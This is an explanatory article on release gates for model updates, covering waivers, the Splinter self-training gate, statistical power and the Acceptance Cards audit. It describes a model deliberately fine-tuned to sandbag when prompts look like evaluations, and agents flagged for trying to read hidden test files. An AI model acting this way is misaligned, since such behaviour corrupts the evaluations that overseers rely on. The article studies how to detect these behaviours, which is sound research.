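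When a candidate must pass every check, each added test is another chance to reject a good one by bad luck, as with NVIDIA's critical benchmarks. A long list of small, noisy tests therefore makes a poor gate. It is better to have a few blocking tests with enough questions and report the rest for information.

### Should a failed stage stop the others?

With a strict sequence, developers see one problem at a time. Suppose a candidate answers too many harmful requests and has also become worse in Spanish. The gate stops at the safety stage, so the team adds examples of refusals and trains again. The team learns about the Spanish problem only after this second run, and then needs a third. If the team had seen both results at the start, one new run might have fixed both problems.

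The gate doesn't have to stop in order to refuse. Replacing the last three lines of `release()` lets both stages finish before the decision:

```python
safe = passes("safety")
behaves = passes("behaviour")
return "promote" if safe and behaves else "refuse"
```

OpenClaw, a software project for AI agents, has a test job for its own code in which every selected phase must pass, but a failure in one phase doesn't cancel the other's diagnostics. Some quality tests also continue after an error, and a separate program reads their recorded status afterwards, so the error can still block the code from passing.

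More results make it easier to find the cause of a failure. Under OpenClaw's *Evidence to keep*, staff must sort failures by whether the fault lies in the product, the test system, the infrastructure or the program that runs the tests, and change the product's code only after confirming a product fault. The same sorting would keep a team from retraining a model when the failure came from a crashed judge.

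Running every check makes less sense before training, because training is the expensive step. After training, developers who keep seeing results on the release questions can adjust the next model to suit those questions. The team could diagnose failures on a separate development set and save the release questions for candidates with no known fault.

### Who may waive a check?

A waiver is a recorded decision to release a candidate despite a particular failed or missing result. A team may have good reason to grant one when keeping the incumbent would do more harm. For example, the incumbent might occasionally show customers a stranger's address, and the candidate might fix this but be slightly worse in Spanish.

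Waivers should be rare. The Corpus' *release gate*, a guide for software teams, gives three honest options when a requirement can't be met: delay the release, drop the part that needs it, or document the limitation, with the name of the person who accepts it and a date for the fix. Delay is most often the right choice, according to the guide. A model is hard to release in parts, but the company could send Spanish-speaking customers to the incumbent and everyone else to the candidate, provided the incumbent's privacy fault can be contained some other way.

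The gate's owner should decide in advance which checks people may waive. OpenClaw's *Release profiles and focused reruns* describes nine combinations of operating system and installation test that nobody can waive in a full run. Only failed tests involving outside model providers or the messaging service Telegram can be waived. According to OpenClaw's *Full release validation*, the project keeps its waiver policy with its code, and the failed tests stay visible in the evidence next to the reasons for waiving them.

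For the customer-service model, the person who grants the waiver should be accountable for any resulting harm and should not have trained the candidate. The head of customer support could accept a small drop in Spanish performance, but a drop in safety should require approval from someone with authority over safety. The developers can argue for that approval but not grant it.

Calibrated Explanations' *Coverage waiver inventory* offers a simple model for the record. This software project keeps a table of exceptions to its code-testing rules, with columns for the module, justification, owner, expiry, status and follow-up. A record for the invented case could look like this:

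| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Check and result | Spanish accuracy, 3 points below the incumbent (tolerance 1 point) |
| State | Failed, waived |
| Candidate | Hash of the exact model |
| Reason | The incumbent discloses other customers' addresses, and the candidate doesn't |
| Granted by | Head of customer support |
| Expiry | 14 days |
| Follow-up | A named engineer adds Spanish conversations and retrains |

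The state stays "failed" because the waiver changes the decision, not the result. The hash prevents anyone from reusing the waiver for the next candidate. After the 14 days, someone has to replace the model, return to the incumbent or ask for a new waiver. If the same check needs a waiver every month, its pass mark is probably wrong, and the owner should change the policy openly.

Signal-quality checks need a stricter waiver rule because waiving one affects every result that depends on it. If a manager waives the check for leaked questions, the accuracy score still can't be trusted. The manager has in effect waived the accuracy test too, and the record should show both as unknown. A broken judge would likewise leave the safety result unknown, and it is nearly always better to repair the judge and wait.

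## Splinter: a check that was not measured counts as failed

A waiver record can list a result as unknown, but release software still needs a rule for handling it. Schröder's *The Frontier Must Grow*, the November 2026 paper that supplied the two exams in the first section, describes such a rule in Splinter. Splinter is the part of a self-training system that chooses the training data and decides whether to release the resulting model. Its gate counts a check that was not measured as failed and gives "not measured" as the reason.

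A missing result can do more harm in a self-training system than in an ordinary pipeline. The current model, which Schröder calls the champion, attempts tasks, and its verified attempts become training data for the next candidate. If a faulty candidate becomes the champion, its faults can enter the training data for every later round.

### The four checks

Splinter's gate promotes a candidate only if it passes four checks, each on material not in its training data. The table shows how these checks apply to a hypothetical candidate whose server never started.

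| Check | Rule | Invented candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Significantly better than the incumbent on new tasks | 19 families won, 6 lost | Passed |
| Retention | No earlier release's test suite down by more than 0.05 | Largest drop 0.03 | Passed |
| Anchor | A fixed set of general tasks down by no more than 0.02 | Drop of 0.01 | Passed |
| Serving | The served model matches the tested model | No answer from the server | Not measured, so failed |

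The improvement check is the exact sign test at the 0.05 level, but it counts families instead of single items. A family is a group of related tasks, such as all the tasks with a fault in the same file. Suppose a candidate learns one trick that repairs eight faults in one file. Eight separate wins and no losses would give p = 1/256, but the test counts them as one win, which is weak evidence of improvement. The candidate must also solve at least as many tasks in total as the incumbent.

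Retention and anchor guard against a candidate that learns one skill and forgets others. This happened in an exploratory run in which a 4-billion-parameter (4B) model learned the programming language Lua from its manual. Some training programs printed pseudo-random numbers, which nobody can predict from the code. After training on them, the candidate passed all four questions on the target skill, up from none, but its passes on other skills fell from 35 to 20. It gave 97 as the numeric code of every string's first character. A test of the target skill alone would have promoted the candidate, but the run's own limit on losses in other skills rejected it.

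A model can behave differently once a server loads it, for instance if the server compresses the parameters or loads the wrong file. Splinter's serving check therefore starts the real server, compares the hash of the candidate's added parameters, and reruns up to eight test questions. At least 75% of the answers must match the earlier ones. The hash reliably catches a wrong file, but with only eight questions, a server fault that changes one answer in five would still pass about 80% of the time. Schröder compared the served and tested versions of a 27B model at 68,407 positions in the text, and both ranked the same next token highest at 97.8% of them.

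### Spoiled attempts

An attempt at a task can be unusable because the test software crashed or because the agent was "exposed", meaning that it tried to reach hidden test files or repeated their contents. Splinter used to leave such attempts out of the comparison, which could hide a decline. In one case, the original model solved 21 of 46 tasks and the candidate solved 15, but 19 of the candidate's attempts were exposed, compared with 9 of the original's. Among the remaining pairs, the candidate had 5 wins and 3 losses, so it looked slightly better even though it had solved six fewer tasks.

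Five wins out of eight is far from significant (p ≈ 0.36), so this candidate would have failed the gate anyway. But with a few more such wins, a worse model could have passed. On 25 October 2026 Schröder changed the rule so that a spoiled attempt counts as unsolved in the total. The candidate now fails because 15 is less than 21, and spoiling attempts it would have lost no longer helps it.

The new rule also counts the incumbent's spoiled attempts as unsolved, so a crash that hits only the incumbent's run lowers the total that the candidate has to match. The sign test still has to show an improvement on the remaining pairs, but a team would be safer rerunning any comparison in which crashes affected one model much more than the other.

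### Immutable releases and rollback

When a candidate passes, Splinter stores it as a release with its parent model, training data, settings and full gate report. Splinter does not overwrite releases. Users reach the model through an alias, a name that points to one release. Promoting a release points the alias to it, and the server switches to that release without a restart.

The alias moves only if it still points to the release the candidate was tested against. Suppose a team tests two candidates against release 5, and the first passes and becomes release 6. The second may also have beaten release 5, but nobody has compared it with release 6, so Splinter does not move the alias.

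A rollback command moves the alias from the current release back to its parent, the release it was trained from. Only a candidate trained from the incumbent can replace it, so the parent is also the model users had before. The command fails if there is no parent. Moving an alias is quick, but a large service may need time to switch safely, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o.

MLflow also has numbered versions and a movable alias, which a team might call "champion". A team can record check results as tags, such as `validation_status:approved`. As with Picochat's labels, the team's own release script has to act on them.

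### Gaps in the gate

Schröder also lists ways the system could accept evidence that meant little. One involved canaries, which in software testing are small probes that give early warning of a fault. Splinter's gate skips its canary check if there are no canaries. In the version the paper mainly describes, the command that trains a model on a code repository built its gate without any, so the check never ran. This is the same mistake as relying on Python's `all`, which returns `True` for an empty list. The "not measured" rule didn't prevent it because that rule covers only the four named checks, and canaries were an addition. A newer version supplies up to 20 canaries from the questions reserved for the exam.

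Another gap was that the software that verifies code repairs accepted a repair if every test command finished with exit code 0, which usually signals success. A command can return 0 without running any tests. Kulkarni (2024), in *Unittest picking up no test is flagged as a failure with python 3.12*, reported a case in Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. One package's test job had run no tests for at least three releases, and the system counted it as a success each time. People noticed only when Python 3.12 began treating an empty run as a failure.

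According to Python's *unittest* documentation, empty runs now have their own exit code, 5. But in one of the documentation's examples, all four tests are skipped and the run still ends with "OK". Splinter's newer version therefore reads the test program's report and checks that every expected test ran and passed. It does this only for commands that come with a list of expected tests, and still relies on the exit code for the rest.

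The anchor check, by contrast, was too strict. With 40 questions, a net loss of one is a drop of 0.025, which exceeds the limit of 0.02. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and they disagree on four questions, the candidate has a 31% chance of losing more than it wins and therefore failing. With 200 questions and 20 disagreements, the limit allows a net loss of four, and the chance of failing falls to about 13%. Schröder has built a 200-question suite and added an option to set the limit as a number of answers instead of a rate, but the default limit is unchanged.

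The retention check can still miss forgotten facts. Splinter builds each retention suite from questions held out when it trained the earlier release. If the subject is a set of facts, the held-out questions concern facts that the model never learned. For example, if a team teaches a model 90 facts about its products and holds out 10, a later candidate could forget all 90 and still pass, because the suite covers only the other 10. Detecting forgetting requires testing facts that the earlier release demonstrably knew.

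### Which gate made each decision

Schröder's experiments used simpler rules than the four-check gate.

| Experiment | Rule for accepting or judging a model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model predicting program output, four series | Development gate, with a separate exam | Higher accuracy in the fourth series |
| 8B model repairing code | Sign test over 46 families | No improvement shown |
| 27B model working as an agent | Any average gain, with no type of task down by more than 0.2 | Two promotions, no gain measured afterwards |
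| 4B model learning from a manual | Gain on one skill, with a limit on other losses | Gains on the system's own questions |

The results are therefore little evidence of how well the full gate works. Most of the evidence for the gate is its code, and Schröder acknowledges that finding a rule in the code doesn't show that the software follows it.

### The development gate that accepted everything

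In the fourth series, the 4B model wrote short Lua programs and predicted what each would print. The Lua interpreter supplied the correct output, and programs that the model got wrong at least once in four attempts became training data. Schröder ran this with four random seeds for three rounds each, which produced 12 candidates.

The development gate tested each candidate on 400 programs outside the training data and accepted any net gain. It also ran a significance test, with a threshold that tightened from 0.025 to 0.0042 over the rounds, but only recorded the result. All 12 candidates passed, including three whose gains were not significant.

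Those three were real improvements. One had 25 wins and 19 losses at the gate (p = 0.226), then 99 wins and 55 losses on the 889-program exam. All three also passed the sign test on the fresh exam that Schröder drew afterwards. In the third series, the gate accepted six candidates without significant gains, and two of them showed no improvement on the exam. Across both series, requiring significance would have blocked two poor candidates and seven that did better on the exam.

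The loose gate did little damage here, probably because most of the candidates were good. They had trained on correct answers from an interpreter, so they were likely to be improvements. A loose gate does much worse when many candidates are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports experiments in which 45.59% of the updates accepted by a loose gate were inferior, compared with 2.78% of those accepted by a method that corrects for repeated attempts.

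On the fresh exam, the first round added almost nothing to the original model's average accuracy of 8.3%, but accuracy rose to 13.8% after the second round and 16.7% after the third. The series still failed the criterion that Schröder had registered before the exam, which required at least three of the four runs to improve significantly in every round, because none did so in the first. The final models were clearly better than the original, with an average gain of 8.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 12.4), but requiring every round to help is stricter than requiring the last model to be worth using.

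A gate that required a significant gain in each round would have blocked the first-round models. That might have done little harm. Models that Schröder trained on the same amount of data, all of it proposed by the original model, reached 14.6%. The remaining difference of 2.1 points could be due to chance.

The gain also has limited practical value because it applies only to answers given without reasoning. The original model got at least 47.3% of the same exam right when it was allowed to reason first.

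### Two promotions without a measured gain

The 27B model trained on its own attempts at tasks such as repairing code and writing software for small devices. After each round, the candidate with the largest average gain replaced the incumbent if its score had not fallen by more than 0.2 on any type of task. The rule didn't require statistical significance.

Two candidates were promoted this way. The first was compared with the original model's results from an older version of the serving software, which had cut some of that model's attempts short. The second candidate's gain was not significant. When the exam was then run on the original model with the same software used for its successors, the first promoted model no longer beat it, and Schröder measured no gain after two rounds.

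The original model already solved about nine tasks in ten, so a few unreliable tasks decided every comparison. Running about a hundred agents on one processor made this worse, because answers slowed down so much that time limits ended attempts that were on the right track. As a result, the original model's measured pass rate was far lower than at one-fifth of the load.

Under the revised protocol, an exam can't be used for a decision if the server or test software ended any attempt. This protects against faults on the incumbent's side, which the rule about spoiled attempts doesn't do. But one crash late in a long exam would make all its results unusable. Rerunning only the affected tasks for both models, under the same load, would waste less work.

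The training did have one apparent benefit. On tasks both models solved, the second promoted model used about a tenth fewer tokens than the original. Schröder noticed this after looking at several comparisons, so the result needs a new test.

### How many families the sign test needs

The sign test's power depends on how many families the two models differ on. This table, based on Schröder's calculations, shows how often a better candidate would pass at the 0.05 level.

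| Non-tied families | Wins needed | Chance of passing if it wins 70% | If it wins 80% | If it wins 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 17% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | 15 | 42% | 80% | 99% |
| 25 | 18 | 51% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 20 | 73% | 97% | nearly 100% |

The chance of passing can fall slightly as families are added, because the number of wins required must be a whole number. With 10 non-tied families, a gate would refuse most candidates that truly win 80% of the time. Schröder therefore planned for about 25 non-tied families and labelled smaller comparisons as pilots.

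In the code-repair experiment, an 8B model trained on a 27B model's successful repairs solved an average of 23 of 46 tasks, against 20 for the untrained version. It won 18 families, lost 12 and tied 16, which gives p = 0.18. It needed to win 20 of the 30 untied families to pass. If its true winning share were 60%, as observed, it would reach 20 only about 29% of the time. Missing that threshold is therefore only weak evidence that training didn't help, and Schröder reports the result as "not shown". A fail-closed gate would keep the incumbent, at the risk of losing a modest improvement.

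Schröder had chosen this candidate because it solved 24.5 tasks on a development set, compared with the original's 19.7 (p = 0.04). Part of that lead was probably luck, which did not carry over to the final exam.

Large exams can have the same problem if the models are similar. On the 322 questions of *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the top five fine-tuned systems differ by at most 2.8 points, but the test can reliably detect only differences of 3.6 points or more. Differences within slices are even harder to detect. The analysis software for *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, labels any slice with fewer than 25 pairs of questions "insufficient sample". A release gate could do the same and treat that label as a missing result.

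### Separating the learner from the examiner

From the second series on, Schröder divided the work between two programs. The learner writes tasks, trains candidates and runs the development gate. The examiner holds the exam and decides whether a candidate has improved. For each candidate, the learner sends the examiner the model's identity and a list of every program used for training or development. The examiner loads the models itself, removes any exam question that matches a listed program, grades the answers and signs a verdict. The verdict contains totals but no questions or individual grades.

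Earlier experiments showed why this was needed. In the second series, three of the four runs reproduced one or two exam programs exactly, and the examiner did not yet remove them. In the run based on the Lua manual, the model received a list of tasks not to repeat that included the test questions. It copied them exactly, and these copies made up most of one round's training tasks.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes another way to keep a system from choosing its own target. Developers write each acceptance test before the feature it protects, and the software reruns the whole set after every change. But people can still adapt a system to an exam they see repeatedly. Schröder designed each series after seeing the previous results on the same 889 questions, so he needed the fresh exam.

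The learner and the examiner are separate programs, but the same operators ran both, so the examiner is not an independent evaluator. Schröder is also the paper's only author. The signature on a verdict stops the learner from altering it, but anyone with the examiner's key could sign a different one. Outsiders can rerun the original exam but not the fresh one, which Schröder has not released. A second version of the examiner reproduced all 12 decisions in the fourth series.

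His reporting gives some reason for trust, because he lists every registered test, including the many that failed, and publishes the details that weaken his main result. An outside team with its own questions would provide much stronger evidence.

### Testing a model against itself

Before the fourth series, the examiner compared the original model with itself. Both copies answered the same 12 of 889 questions correctly. In later comparisons, any discordant item (a question that only one model answered correctly) therefore came from a difference between the models, not from noise in the exam.

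Many tests are less stable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a benchmark in which a language model judges answers. Judging the same answers again with the same settings moved the total score by only about a point, but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts.

This kind of noise can hide a real improvement. Suppose a candidate gains 20 questions out of 1,000 and loses none. With a stable test, p is about one in a million. If noise adds 100 wins and 100 losses, the candidate has 120 wins and 100 losses, p rises to about 0.10, and the candidate fails the gate.

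Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services can still give different answers to the same request even when the model is set to choose its most likely next token every time. The main reason, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is that the number of requests a server processes together keeps changing. Schröder found a similar effect on his own server, which switches to a different calculation when it handles five or more requests at once.

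But even with one request at a time, an agent solved three of eight tasks on one run and five on the next. On the larger set of 46 tasks, the same model solved 30, 31 and 26 in three runs. A gate that ran each model only once could count this variation as an improvement. For the final code-repair exam, Schröder ran every task with three random seeds and averaged the results, which triples the number of runs.

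## Acceptance Cards: held-out gains that did not survive fresh questions

Repeating a test reduces the noise in a model's answers but doesn't add questions, so a gain on a few dozen questions may still shrink on new ones. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found this in *Acceptance Cards* when they checked methods meant to make fine-tuning safer.

The Acceptance Cards standard judges the research claim that a fine-tuning recipe (a particular way of running the training) shrinks the gap between a model's behaviour under evaluation and its behaviour in ordinary use. Meeting the standard is evidence for that claim only, and doesn't certify any model for deployment. The claim still matters to a release gate because all of a gate's evidence comes from tests. A model that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test could pass every check and then act differently with users.

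An Acceptance Card is a form that borrows the format of a model card but records the evidence for one such claim.

### The gap and its change

Konrad and colleagues created the gap on purpose. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, to do worse on exam questions when the prompt looked like an evaluation. Researchers call deliberate underperformance of this kind sandbagging. The gap and its change are

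$$\text{gap} = r_D - r_E, \qquad \Delta\text{gap} = \text{gap}_{\text{recipe}} - \text{gap}_{\text{baseline}},$$

where $r_D$ is the model's accuracy when prompts look like ordinary use and $r_E$ its accuracy when they look like an evaluation. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned without the recipe. A negative change means that the recipe shrank the gap.

A gap can shrink for a good or a bad reason, as these invented figures show:

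| | Ordinary use | Evaluation | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 20% | 30 points | |
| Recipe A | 50% | 40% | 10 points | −20 |
| Recipe B | 30% | 20% | 10 points | −20 |

Recipe A gets the model to show more of its ability under evaluation. Recipe B only makes the model worse in ordinary use, but it changes the gap by the same amount. The card therefore has a separate line for the change in ordinary-use accuracy, which the paper calls the deployment-accuracy cost.

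### The four diagnostics

A recipe gets a full pass only if it passes all four checks.

| Diagnostic | Evidence | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered bootstrap | 48 held-out questions, each in 20 templates | The whole 95% interval for the change is below zero |
| Fresh subjects | 300 questions on subjects absent from training | The reduction exceeds two standard errors, calculated in two ways |
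| Mechanism | The change in the model's parameters | The change is of the type the recipe claims to make |
| Transfer | The same recipe on a second task | Both gaps shrink, by similar amounts |

The mechanism check starts from two directions in which training could move the parameters. One improves the model's answers on the task, and the other creates the gap. The check measures how far the recipe moved the parameters in each direction:

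$$\rho = \frac{|\text{movement in the gap direction}|}{|\text{movement in the task direction}|}.$$

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters 10 units in the task direction and 9 in the gap direction, so ρ, the ratio of gap movement to task movement, is 0.9. A recipe that shrinks every change might move them 5 and 4.5 units, which leaves ρ at 0.9. A recipe that specifically reduces movement in the gap direction might move them 10 and 3 units, which lowers ρ to 0.3. A recipe described as shrinkage passes if ρ is at least 0.6, and one described as targeting the gap passes if ρ is below 0.6.

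In the audit, plain fine-tuning with no defence had a ratio of 0.891, so it would pass as shrinkage. Such a pass is therefore weak evidence that a recipe does anything useful. A release gate can omit this check because users are affected by how a model behaves, not by why it behaves that way.

For the transfer check, the researchers use the recipe with the same settings on another task, such as one that makes a model sycophantic. The model must have a measurable gap on that task without the recipe. The recipe must shrink the gap on both tasks, by amounts that differ by no more than two standard errors.

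### Why 48 questions in 20 templates are not 960 questions

Each of the 48 questions appears in ten templates worded like an evaluation and ten worded like ordinary use, so each model gives 960 answers. A model that never learned the fact behind a question will probably answer it wrong in most templates, so one unlucky choice of question can affect many answers.

The clustered bootstrap deals with this by keeping each question's answers together. It draws 48 questions at random from the original 48, allowing repeats, and takes all 20 answers for each question drawn. It then recalculates the change in the gap. After 5,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For their closest recipe, Konrad and colleagues got an interval 22.7 points wide this way, compared with 10.4 points when they drew single answers.

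*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the formula that survey statisticians use for this problem:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1).$$

Here ρ measures how closely answers to the same question agree, usually from 0 to 1 (it is not the ratio above), and $\bar{n}$ is the number of answers per question. With ten answers per question in each wording style, the design effect is 1 if the answers are unrelated and 10 if they always agree, in which case the extra templates add nothing. The two interval widths imply a design effect of about (22.7/10.4)², or 4.8, so the 960 answers gave roughly as much information as 200 independent ones.

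Using the ordinary standard error instead of the clustered one understates the uncertainty by an amount that depends on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated both for Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one. Readers can easily miss the mistake because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, the score stays the same and only the interval narrows.

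Even the clustered interval may be slightly too narrow. A related method tends to understate the uncertainty when there are too few clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum.

### Fresh and reused questions

The recipe that came closest to passing the audit was AC-AdamW, a version of a standard training algorithm that adds a penalty for changing 50 especially influential neurons. It shrank the gap by 15.6 points on the 48 held-out questions, but by only 5.2 points on the 300 fresh questions, from 31.2 to 26.0, short of the 7.4 needed to pass. Two more runs with different random seeds shrank it by 5.4 and 4.7 points. In one run, a related recipe, Gated AC-AdamW, closed the gap completely on its training questions but left a gap of 37.7 points on the held-out ones.

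Konrad and colleagues favour the explanation that AC-AdamW works mainly on the subjects it was trained on. Luck could also explain much of the difference. The 95% interval for the first result runs from 4.6 to 27.3 points, so a true reduction of about 5 points is compatible with both tests. The three runs don't rule out luck, because they all used the same questions.

The recipe may still have an effect. The 5.2-point reduction on the fresh questions is about 1.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but falls short of the rule. If the true reduction is 5.2 points, the test would need about 600 questions to give the recipe an even chance of passing the rule.

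NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has wider intervals because the questions are themselves a sample. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A release gate usually needs generalised accuracy because customers will ask new questions.

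Reusing a held-out set adds another problem, because part of the chosen model's score is luck. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrated this on artificial data and proposed letting analysts query the held-out set only through an algorithm that limits what they learn from it. Scores alone can guide the next choice, so hiding the questions isn't enough, according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026). This limits what a team can expect from secret tests, although secrecy does prevent a model from training on the questions. The programme NIST began in July 2026, for example, keeps its data from developers (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

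Reusing a test set often does less damage in practice than theory suggests. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing training settings on a validation set with choosing them on the test set itself, using 36,000 models trained on five benchmarks. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark. But in 20 of the 24 main comparisons, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. The paper also cites replications of two well-known image benchmarks in which accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on new test sets, mostly because the new images were harder or different.

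The rankings held because every model had the same advantage, so this is only limited reassurance for a release gate. If a team tunes only the candidate on the release questions, the candidate gains an unearned lead over the incumbent, and even a small lead can affect the decision when the tolerance is one point.

### Missing evidence and undefined results

The standard has four labels:

| Label | Meaning | What to do next |
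|---|---|---|
| Full-card pass | All four checks ran and passed | Report the claim, with its cost |
| Near miss | Some checks passed, but at least one failed or has no result | Improve the recipe or fill the gap in the evidence |
| Missing evidence | A check never ran | Run it |
| Undefined | The check can't give a meaningful answer | Find a task on which it can |

AC-AdamW's transfer result is undefined because the baseline model got every sycophancy question wrong when the prompt looked like an evaluation. With baseline accuracy at zero, the comparison has no usable starting point, so the result is not evidence for or against the recipe.

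Konrad and colleagues refuse to count such a result as a pass, even though the recipe can't change the baseline, because doing so would treat missing evidence as success on the only check of transfer. It would also reward researchers for picking a second task on which nothing can be measured.

Release gates can have undefined results too. Suppose the incumbent gets a score of zero on a new Spanish test. The candidate can't score lower, so a check for losses will always pass. The gate should report this check as undefined and keep the incumbent until the owner supplies an easier test or sets a minimum score. "Not run" would be the wrong label, because running the same test again wouldn't help.

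A partial result is still worth publishing under the standard, but with narrower wording. A researcher whose recipe passes only the bootstrap may say that the reduction is statistically reliable on that set of questions, but not that the recipe is a defence or that it generalises.

### What the audit found

The audit covered 46 cells, most of which are one recipe trained with one random seed on one task and model. None passed all four checks, but 31 were ineligible because they lacked the data for the clustered bootstrap (another passage gives 32). The total also includes several baselines, which have no recipe to judge, and a toy model. Only one cell, for a published method called SafeLoRA, had a result for every check.

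The finding therefore mostly reflects how little evidence existed, and is a much weaker guide to how many recipes fail. Much of that evidence would take little compute to collect, since by the paper's estimate all four checks take less than an hour per cell on one GPU.

Nine cells had usable results for both the bootstrap and the fresh subjects, and none passed both. Konrad and colleagues take this as evidence that the two checks catch different faults, but the small size of the first test, 48 questions, may be just as important. One run of a recipe called Attack-Aware shrank the gap by 8.3 points on the fresh questions, enough to pass. On the 48 questions, its interval ran from a reduction of 27.1 points to an increase of 9.4. The midpoint is a reduction of about 9 points, almost the same as on the fresh questions, so the recipe probably failed the first test because 48 questions were too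 few to confirm an effect of that size.

AC-AdamW had the opposite pattern, passing the bootstrap but failing on fresh subjects. Its accuracy in ordinary use also fell by 11.9 points on the 48 questions, from 52.9% to 41.0%. The gap shrank by 15.6 points, so accuracy under evaluation must have risen by only 3.7. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement came from the model getting worse at ordinary use, which makes AC-AdamW look much more like the invented Recipe B than Recipe A.

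### SafeLoRA's result

LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added parameters. SafeLoRA modifies the result. It compares the model's chat version with the base version from before safety training and treats the difference as a safety direction. In layers where fine-tuning has moved the model away from that direction, SafeLoRA projects the change back onto it.

On Gemma-2-2B-it, SafeLoRA failed all four checks:

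| Diagnostic | SafeLoRA's result | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered bootstrap | Between 16.0 points smaller and 6.3 larger | Whole interval below zero |
| Fresh subjects | 2.7 points smaller | More than 4.1 |
| Mechanism | 0.891 | Below 0.6 |
| Transfer | 30.0 points smaller on the second task, 2.7 on the first | A difference of at most 6.5 |

The mechanism result depends on how Konrad and colleagues classified SafeLoRA. They classed it as targeting the gap, which is their interpretation and not a term its developers used. If they had classed it as shrinkage, it would have passed the mechanism check and failed the other three.

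Oddly, SafeLoRA failed the transfer test because it did far better on the second task than on the first. The rule is meant to test whether an effect carries over consistently, but a reader who sees only "failed transfer" would probably assume the effect disappeared. It is also unclear why sycophancy counts as a usable second task for SafeLoRA but an undefined one for AC-AdamW.

Konrad and colleagues say that their result concerns only this artificial gap on one model and is not a general judgement of SafeLoRA. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Safe LoRA* to keep models refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, and a method can do that well while doing little about sandbagging. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.66 with ordinary LoRA and 1.06 with SafeLoRA, which was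 about the same as before the training.

### Is the standard too strict?

If nothing passes a standard, it may be impossible to meet, and failing it would then tell us little about a recipe. Konrad and colleagues reply that each check catches a different error, and that the full claim is stronger than "this recipe improved one set of questions". They also argue that a recipe could in principle pass all four checks. Their software passes an invented card with four good results, but this shows only that the software works.

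The figures in Acceptance Cards suggest that its transfer rule is too strict. Without any recipe, the gap was 31 points on the fresh sandbagging questions and 48 to 53 points on sycophancy. A perfect recipe would remove both gaps, so the two reductions would differ by at least 17 points. The rule allowed a difference of about 10 points in the AC-AdamW comparisons and 6.5 for SafeLoRA, so a perfect recipe would fail. Comparing the share of each gap that a recipe removes would fix this.

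The other checks are easier to defend. Requiring a reduction to exceed two standard errors is ordinary practice, and testing on more questions would help good recipes pass. How far AC-AdamW fell short on fresh subjects depends on the details of the calculation. An earlier draft, *A Minimum Acceptance Standard for Safe Fine-Tuning Defense Evaluations*, put the gap at about 0.6 points, and the later version put it at 2.2.

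The range of models is a more serious limit. Gemma-2-2B-it has about 2 billion parameters, and the paper describes its runs on three other small models as spot-checks. On one of them, Llama-3-8B, the baseline gap was positive on 48 questions but reversed on a larger set, so there was no stable gap for a recipe to shrink. Konrad and colleagues expect the procedure to apply to larger models but do not claim that the results will. A gap that a model develops without deliberate training might also respond differently to the same recipes.

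### What a release gate can borrow

The customer-service company from earlier could collect new questions for each release from conversations held after it gathered the training data. The incumbent should answer them too, because new questions may be harder than old ones. After the decision, the company can move the questions to its development set. The main expense is having people write or check the correct answers each time.

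Clustering can change the verdict. Suppose the test has 200 questions, each in English and Spanish, and the candidate wins on 22 of the 400 items and loses on 8. The sign test gives p = 0.008, so the candidate passes. But if every win and loss occurs in both languages, the candidate has won only 11 questions and lost 4, which gives p = 0.059, and it fails. Splinter's rule of counting families of tasks prevents the same mistake.

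When a question has mixed results across its versions, Miller's clustered formula for paired comparisons is more suitable. It can be written as

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on item $i$, $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $n$ is the number of items and $c$ is a cluster, here one question in both languages. In the example, the candidate leads by 3.5 points. The standard error is 1.4 points if all 400 items count separately and 1.9 points with clustering. *evalci* (2026), an open Python library, can resample whole clusters, so a team doesn't have to write this code itself.

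Reporting the cost beside the gain can also change which candidate a team picks. In an independent test of SafeLoRA, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems:

| Version | Correct answers | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7% | 2.5% |
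| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8% | 3.2% |

A team that looked only at harmful responses would choose the safest checkpoint, which is 0.7 points better on that measure than the most accurate checkpoint but 18 points less accurate. The trade-off also varies by model. On science questions, SafeLoRA made Qwen-3-8B both less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA did.

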